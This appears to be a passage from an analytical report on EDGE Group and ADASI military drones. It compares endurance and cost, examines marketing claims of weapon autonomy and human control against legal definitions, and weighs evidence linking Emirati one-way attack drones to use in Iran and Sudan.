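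The Reach-S needs 2 hours 40 minutes for the round trip, which leaves about 21 hours over the target. The faster Jernas-S needs 1 hour 50 minutes, which leaves about 13 hours over the target with a surveillance load and 8 with a full payload, such as bombs and a turret. If the Jernas-S flew out and back at a more economical 150 km/h, its time over the target would fall by about 50 minutes.

The Reach-S's 21 hours are more fairly compared with the 13 hours than with the 8, because EDGE has not published an endurance for a fully loaded Reach-S. It too would have less time when armed, since bombs under the wings add drag as well as weight. The 21 hours are also based on an endurance that EDGE had not yet tested as of November 2023.

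The Jernas-S's own figures look conservative by comparison. Its tank holds 250 litres and its engine burns 13.5 litres an hour, which would give 18.5 hours rather than the stated 15. With a full payload, it could carry only roughly 205 litres without exceeding its maximum weight, enough for about 15 hours at the same rate. The stated 10 hours with that load presumably allow for drag, a reserve and higher fuel consumption. A heavy radar inside the fuselage might therefore reduce endurance less than bombs of the same weight.

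For a constant watch on one place, the Jernas-S's shorter endurance matters less than it appears from the table. Two drones of either model could do the job by taking turns. Each Jernas-S would have more than 11 hours on the ground between flights, or about six with a full payload, for refuelling and repairs. The Jernas-S pair would need to fly nearly two sorties a day, compared with just over one for the Reach-S pair, which means more take-offs and landings and more work for ground crews. But the two Jernas-S drones would cost about $440,000 instead of $2.2 million.

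Price matters even more if the enemy can shoot drones down. Losing one Reach-S would cost as much as losing five Jernas-S drones, and a force that expects losses may prefer more drones to longer flights. But the saving on a complete system would be smaller, because the $1.1 million excludes the ground station, and EDGE has not made clear whether its prices include the cameras. A good camera turret could be one of the most expensive parts of a $220,000 aircraft.

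Al Bannai told Binnie in 2023 that rival drones sold for $3.5–5 million, and in 2025 he said the Jeer cost 10% of the market price. By his own figures, it would be 10 to 14%. The claim would be misleading if the rivals' prices include ground stations or sensors that the Jeer's price leaves out.

The cheaper Jernas-S has an engine from Zongshen, a Chinese manufacturer, while the Reach-S has an Austrian Rotax engine. The change may have saved money, but it did not make EDGE less dependent on foreign suppliers.

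### The larger aircraft

EDGE has also announced three larger drones, but there is no clear report that any of them has flown at full size. The Reach-M, launched in November 2023, has a take-off weight of 1,500 kg and a payload of 350 kg, nearly three times that of the Reach-S. *UAE's Edge Group launches new unmanned aircraft, effectors* (Jennings, 2023) showed only an artist's impression. EDR Magazine's *Dubai Air Show 2023* (2023) described an example on display with its bombs and reported that final flight tests were expected by 2024, but no result seems to have followed. EDGE Group's *EDGE Product Launches at Dubai Airshow 2025* (2025) included the Jernas-M among 42 products. EDGE Group's *JERNAS-M* lists a payload of 280 kg and an endurance of 20 hours, or 12 with a full load. It gives the line-of-sight range as 200 km in one place and 3,600 km in another. The larger figure must be how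 far the drone can fly on its fuel, since 20 hours at 180 km/h is 3,600 km.

The Jeniah is a jet meant to be hard to detect on radar, with a 480 kg payload in an internal bay and a top speed above 1,000 km/h. In March 2024 EDGE posted a video of what it called a Jeniah flight test, giving a speed of 1,050 km/h. Dubois's *EDGE moves forward with flight testing of JENIAH, UAE's unmanned combat aircraft* (2024) reported that a scale model had made the first flight. The full-size aircraft had not flown when Aviation Week wrote about it before IDEX 2025. Times Aerospace's *The spirit of the Jeniah UCAV continues to evolve* (2025) reported that EDGE had yet to choose an engine and did not expect a flight for three or four years. The 1,050 km/h figure is therefore either the scale model's speed or the planned speed of the full-size aircraft.

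## What ADASI claims about autonomy, and what is known of use

EDGE markets many of its drones as autonomous, a word that can refer to at least five functions: taking off and landing, following a route, tracking an object that somebody has chosen, selecting a target, and attacking it. Autopilots have handled take-off, landing and routes for decades. For tracking, the operator marks an object such as a truck on the video, and image software finds it in each new frame and turns the camera to keep it in view. For target selection, the software itself chooses which truck to pursue.

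An autonomous weapon both selects and attacks its targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes a definition that the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons circulated on 5 June 2026. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention from the person operating them. The US Defense Department's definition is similar but includes the words "once activated", so a weapon can qualify even if a person switched it on. A guided bomb that steers itself to a set of coordinates and explodes doesn't qualify, because a person chose the coordinates.

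Lawyers disagree about what selecting a target means. Sari imagines an operator who tells a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain description. If the weapon finds a match, one could say that they selected the target together or that the weapon did it alone. This matters because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular tank can check that tank before launch, but one who sends it to look for tanks can't, because nobody yet knows which vehicle it will hit. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that operators must still finish the check before launch. Sari argues that they cannot, since the duty concerns the actual object attacked. That argument is harder to answer the longer a weapon searches and the wider the area it covers.

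Some weapons have long worked this way. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

### Flying alone and choosing targets

The published control modes of the Garmousha and the Reach-S cover flight. According to Parakala, a crew can fly the Garmousha remotely or load GPS coordinates for it to follow. A 2023 EDGE Group brochure lists a "fully automatic flight system" with automatic take-off and landing for the Reach-S. Janes lists automatic take-off and landing and pre-planned flight paths for the larger Reach-M. The crew would normally supply the target coordinates or laser spot for the DS-16 bombs that the Reach-S drops.

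The claims of autonomy have grown stronger over time, with no sign that the drones gained a new ability. When EDGE Group announced the order for 100 Reach-S drones in November 2023, it was now calling their take-off and landing "autonomous". An undated Arabian Defence article, *EDGE Leads the Way in Fully Autonomous Air Systems for Defence*, credits the same aircraft with "fully autonomous flight". In its February 2025 product list, EDGE Group (2025) defined "autonomous operation" for one small battery-powered drone as "Take-off, landing, flight plan".

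EDGE Group uses "autonomous" even more loosely for ADASI's Rash kits, which turn a mortar round into a small satellite-guided glide bomb. An early EDGE product catalogue describes the flight control as "fully autonomous" but lists the targeting as "fixed coordinates", so the munition controls its own glide to a point that somebody else has chosen. The 14.5 kg Rash-2M can also attack a "target of opportunity", meaning one that turns up during the mission, but the catalogue does not specify who picks it. Al Defaiya's *EDGE Unveils First UAE-Made Family of Smart Loitering Munitions* (2021) reports that the UAE armed forces ordered the Rash 2 in February 2021 under an AED55 million ($15 million) contract with ADASI, the first for the product.

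EDGE presented several loitering munitions at the same fair, IDEX 2021. The Shadow 50 carries a 50 kg payload, and the jet-powered Shadow 25 carries half as much. EDGE said both were for fixed targets and could navigate by video if satellite signals failed. The RW-24 Seeker, a new version of an existing munition, has a "thermal automatic seeker" for hitting moving targets. The launch text could describe a weapon that only tracks a vehicle the operator has locked it onto, or one that searches for a heat source after launch and selects it as the target.

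| System | What the weapon or aircraft does itself | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Garmousha | follows loaded GPS points, or a crew flies it remotely | no claim of target selection |
| Reach-S | flies, takes off and lands | no claim of target selection |
| Reach-M | takes off, lands and follows planned paths | no claim of target selection |
| Rash 2 | glides to its target | a person sets coordinates; unclear for targets of opportunity |
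| Shadow 25 and 50 | navigate by satellite or video | fixed targets |
| RW-24 Seeker | homes on heat | unclear |
| QX-1 to QX-4 | "target and strike" using AI | unclear; operators have live video |
| Vortex-E | detects, classifies and pursues drones | unclear; "minimal operator input" |

### The QX family

EDGE's boldest claim of 2021, according to the launch text in Al Defaiya, was that its QX drones "use sophisticated AI algorithms to target and strike", with a circular error probable of 1 m. The QX family consists of four small electric drones that take off vertically.

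The smallest, the QX-1, weighs 3 kg, fits in a backpack and can fly for 20 minutes. The QX-2 can either drop a guided weapon or crash into its target. The QX-3 and QX-4 weigh 20 kg each. The QX-3 carries up to four guided munitions and the QX-4 up to two, so both could presumably drop their weapons and return, but EDGE called all four models loitering munitions. It did not specify whether the 1 m figure applied to the drones, the munitions they drop, or both. Its early catalogue listed all four as in development. The later QX-5 and QX-6 are surveillance and cargo aircraft.

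The 1 m figure, like the DS-16's 10 m, is the distance within which half the shots should land. If the errors are normally distributed, with equal spread in every direction and centred on the aim point, the share landing within r metres is 1 − 2^(−r²), or about 90% within 1.8 m and 94% within 2 m. The launch text contains no information on how many shots EDGE fired, what it fired at, or whether the figure came from tests.

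Even a well-tested accuracy figure would measure only the distance from the aim point, so a weapon that misidentified an ambulance as an armoured car and hit the middle of its roof, as aimed, would have an error of zero.

The accuracy claim suggests that the AI might help guide the drone onto its target. Ordinary satellite navigation is often off by a few metres, so a weapon that reliably lands within one or two probably steers by camera at the end of its flight. Army Recognition's *ADASI from UAE develops QX-4 kamikaze drone* (2021) describes a daylight and thermal "tracker and seeker" in the QX-4's nose turret. An operator can control the drone from a ground station, over a link that carries video and commands. According to ADASI's product text in Army Technology's *ADASI QX Series*, video from the QX-3 and QX-4 lets operators "respond to changing realities in real time".

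The simplest reading is that the operator picks a target on the screen and the software tracks it during the attack, which a marketing department could loosely describe as using AI to target and strike. But the same camera and link would also suit software that proposes targets or picks them itself. Live video lets a person watch, but it doesn't prove that the weapon needs that person's approval to strike.

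EDGE does not appear to have disclosed which objects the software can recognise, how often it misidentifies them, or whether an operator must approve each strike. It is also unclear what a QX does if jamming cuts the link to its operator, who can be up to 40 km away in the case of the QX-4. If the drone lost contact in the last few seconds of an attack, it could break off, continue towards the target the operator had chosen, or look for another. Looking for another target would make it an autonomous weapon, at least for those few seconds.

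### Why brochures can't settle it

Researchers have run into the same problem with loitering munitions from other countries. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertised most existing types as having a "human in the loop", meaning that an operator approves the strike, monitors it over a two-way link, and can call it off. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the types in service, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. EDGE's claim for the QX was therefore unusual for its time, and one might expect more detail to support it.

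The published record is also weak evidence of how armed forces use these weapons. Watts and Bode relied partly on manufacturers' brochures for their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), and had neither used the weapons nor watched their tests. They warn that descriptions of autonomy can be vague or contradictory, and that a weapon may have automatic features its users never switch on. A company may overstate a weapon's autonomy by presenting a simple tracker as advanced AI, or understate it by advertising human approval when the software would work just as well without it.

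Human approval can also involve very little control. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting has already reduced operators' ability to judge a situation for themselves, which may leave their control "more nominal than meaningful". For example, an operator who has five seconds to accept a box drawn around a blurred figure would still count as being in the loop. Even if ADASI confirmed that a person approves every QX strike, assessing that person's control would require knowing what they see and how long they have to decide.

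### The Vortex-E and the 2026 naval demonstration

EDGE now makes its strongest claim about autonomy for a defensive weapon, the Vortex-E, which it unveiled at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025. The Vortex-E is a small interceptor that destroys other drones by hitting them, without explosives. Defcros News' *Dubai Airshow* attributes it to ADASI, though other reports credit only EDGE.

According to Army Recognition, the interceptor can "autonomously detect, classify, and pursue airborne threats with minimal operator input". It combines radar and video to change course in flight, and EDGE offers it singly or in swarms. Military Periscope's *VORTEX-E* describes it as "fully autonomous" but also mentions a manual capability. It lists the weapon as in development and says it could enter service in 2027 or 2028.

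Detecting, classifying and pursuing come very close to selecting a target. It is unclear whether "minimal" input includes a person's approval before the collision. If it doesn't, the Vortex-E would seem to meet the UN chair's definition. An operator facing a swarm may not have time to consider every drone in it, which is a practical reason to leave approval out. The risk to people is also lower than with a weapon that attacks vehicles or infantry, and the closest comparison is the Phalanx. It would still be serious if the software mistook a light aircraft for a drone.

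EDGE deployed the Vortex-E at a UAE Navy demonstration in October 2026, in which the US Navy also took part. Naval Today's *EDGE supports UAE Navy trial of autonomous systems* (2026) mostly describes unmanned boats on reconnaissance and protection missions. It does not mention the Vortex-E intercepting anything, so the system's role could have been anything from a static display to a live test.

The demonstration also included HADAF, a targeting system that EDGE described as based on military doctrine and rules of engagement. Sari distinguishes software that advises people on targets from weapons that apply force themselves. HADAF sounds like advisory software, but Naval Today does not report whether its results go to a person or directly to a weapon.

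Al Marar, EDGE's chief executive, described the arrangement as "people defining the mission and AI managing how it is carried out". That could describe very different amounts of human control. The mission a person defines could be for a boat to patrol a channel and report what it detects, or for a group of interceptors to destroy every drone that enters a zone, in which case the software would choose each target.

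### Positions on human control

Other EDGE executives have been no more specific. In January 2024 Ahmed Al Khoori, the group's senior vice-president for strategy, told Combs (2024, *AI has changed defence industry expectations, says Edge executive*) that an autonomous system now meant one "that can decide for the end user". He also wanted algorithms that would greatly reduce collateral damage, and systems that carried out their missions "in an ethical form". He expected AI to drive most or all of EDGE's products within two or three years.

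That November, Al Bannai said in a public discussion of the ethics of military AI that EDGE's technology had many applications and that it was our choice how we used them (Al Khawaldeh, *Experts discuss ethics of new tech in defence strategy*, 2024). In May 2026, Al Marar said that AI tools for mission planning were already finding better ways to deploy equipment than people expected (Breaking Defense, *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships*, 2026).

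The phrase "keeping humans in the loop" appears in a press release carried by Zawya, but the release is about a logistics platform, a project by EDGE and three partners. None of these statements commits EDGE to having a person approve each attack. EDGE may have such a rule internally, and the UAE armed forces may impose their own.

Campaigners want governments to make such rules binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, calls for a new treaty to ensure "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025). Its *Box V* (2026) welcomed draft UN language under which people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Human Rights Watch, a founding member, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human input (*Killer Robots*).

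In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the UN text to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. By September, it called the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

These concerns are about a whole class of weapons and apply unevenly to EDGE's products. A ban on targeting people would barely affect the Vortex-E, which attacks drones. It could cover the QX-1, which EDGE offered for "discreet, targeted attacks", but only if the QX-1 chooses its own targets. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Al-Monitor (2026) reported at the time that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly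 targeting people.

### Drones found in Iran and Sudan

The best evidence that EDGE's drones have been used in combat comes from Armament Research Services (ARES), a consultancy that identifies weapons. It concerns one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode there. In *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, Ball attributes three models to "EDGE Group, and its subsidiaries" with moderate-to-high confidence. ARES has temporarily numbered them TMID-0013, TMID-0014 and TMID-0015. Iranian media photographed TMID-0015 in Iran during the 2026 war. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army since 2023, have used the other two.

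The strongest link is the Modamer, a 34.5 kg fragmentation warhead that both TMID-0014 and TMID-0015 carry and that EDGE's subsidiary Halcon advertised on a web page until at least September 2023. The two also have the same engine, the same actuators and similar small stickers, probably from quality control. TMID-0014 has the longer history in the UAE. Satellite images from March 2021 show three matching aircraft at a UAE test site, and the UAE displayed both TMID-0013 and TMID-0014 at a joint exercise with Malaysia in February 2023.

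This is good evidence that the UAE had all three drones or closely related models, and that EDGE supplied an important part of two. The evidence that EDGE made the complete aircraft is somewhat weaker, because another company could have bought Halcon's warhead. It is weakest for TMID-0013, which carried an ordinary 81 mm mortar round, so the attribution depends mostly on the drone's similar construction and its appearance beside TMID-0014 at the exercise.

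Ball names ADASI but does not confirm that it made any of the three. ADASI makes the Shadow 50-P, a one-way attack drone whose two-cylinder engine resembles the one in TMID-0014 and TMID-0015. It has also shown its Rash munitions with the Serbian UT M18 fuze, the same type that investigators found on Modamer warheads in Sudan. The warheads in Iran had a different fuze. ADASI is a plausible manufacturer because it already builds this kind of weapon, but another company could have bought similar engines and the same fuze.

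ADASI's third connection is a munitions contract. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined images of crates of Serbian 120 mm thermobaric bombs in RSF hands. Markings on the crates showed that the UAE armed forces had acquired the bombs, made in 2020, under a contract with ADASI. An unmarked vertical take-off drone dropped these bombs, and Human Rights Watch could not identify its maker. The organisation suggested that the UAE might have supplied the RSF, but called for further investigation into how and when the bombs reached Sudan.

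The UAE has repeatedly denied supporting the RSF. But in September 2026, Ball reports, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that people and entities in the UAE, among other countries, had facilitated the RSF's operations. ADASI did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre contacted it about the Human Rights Watch findings, according to the Centre's *Sudan*.

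Ball's report includes no reply from EDGE or the UAE, and the Emirati statements about attacks on Iran came before the drone finds. In early March the foreign ministry said that the country had not decided to change its defensive posture (Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026)). On 8 March an Emirati official dismissed reports of a strike on an Iranian desalination plant as "fake news" (QOSHE's *'Fake news': Emirati official rejects Israeli reports UAE struck Iran* (2026)). Iranian media showed the first engine wreckage that Ball links to these drones on 20 March, and published photographs with Modamer warheads on 29 March. Ball concludes that the UAE had probably taken part in attacks on Iran by 20 March.

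When Breaking Defense asked Al Marar in May which EDGE systems had helped defend the UAE against Iran, he named equipment for jamming and deceiving drones. The question was about defence, so his answer does not show whether attack drones were used.

Ball does not describe how any of the three models finds its target. A one-way attack drone can fly to coordinates its crew loaded before launch, and EDGE sold the Shadow 50 for use against fixed targets. Wreckage from a successful attack would look much the same whether a person or a program had chosen the target.
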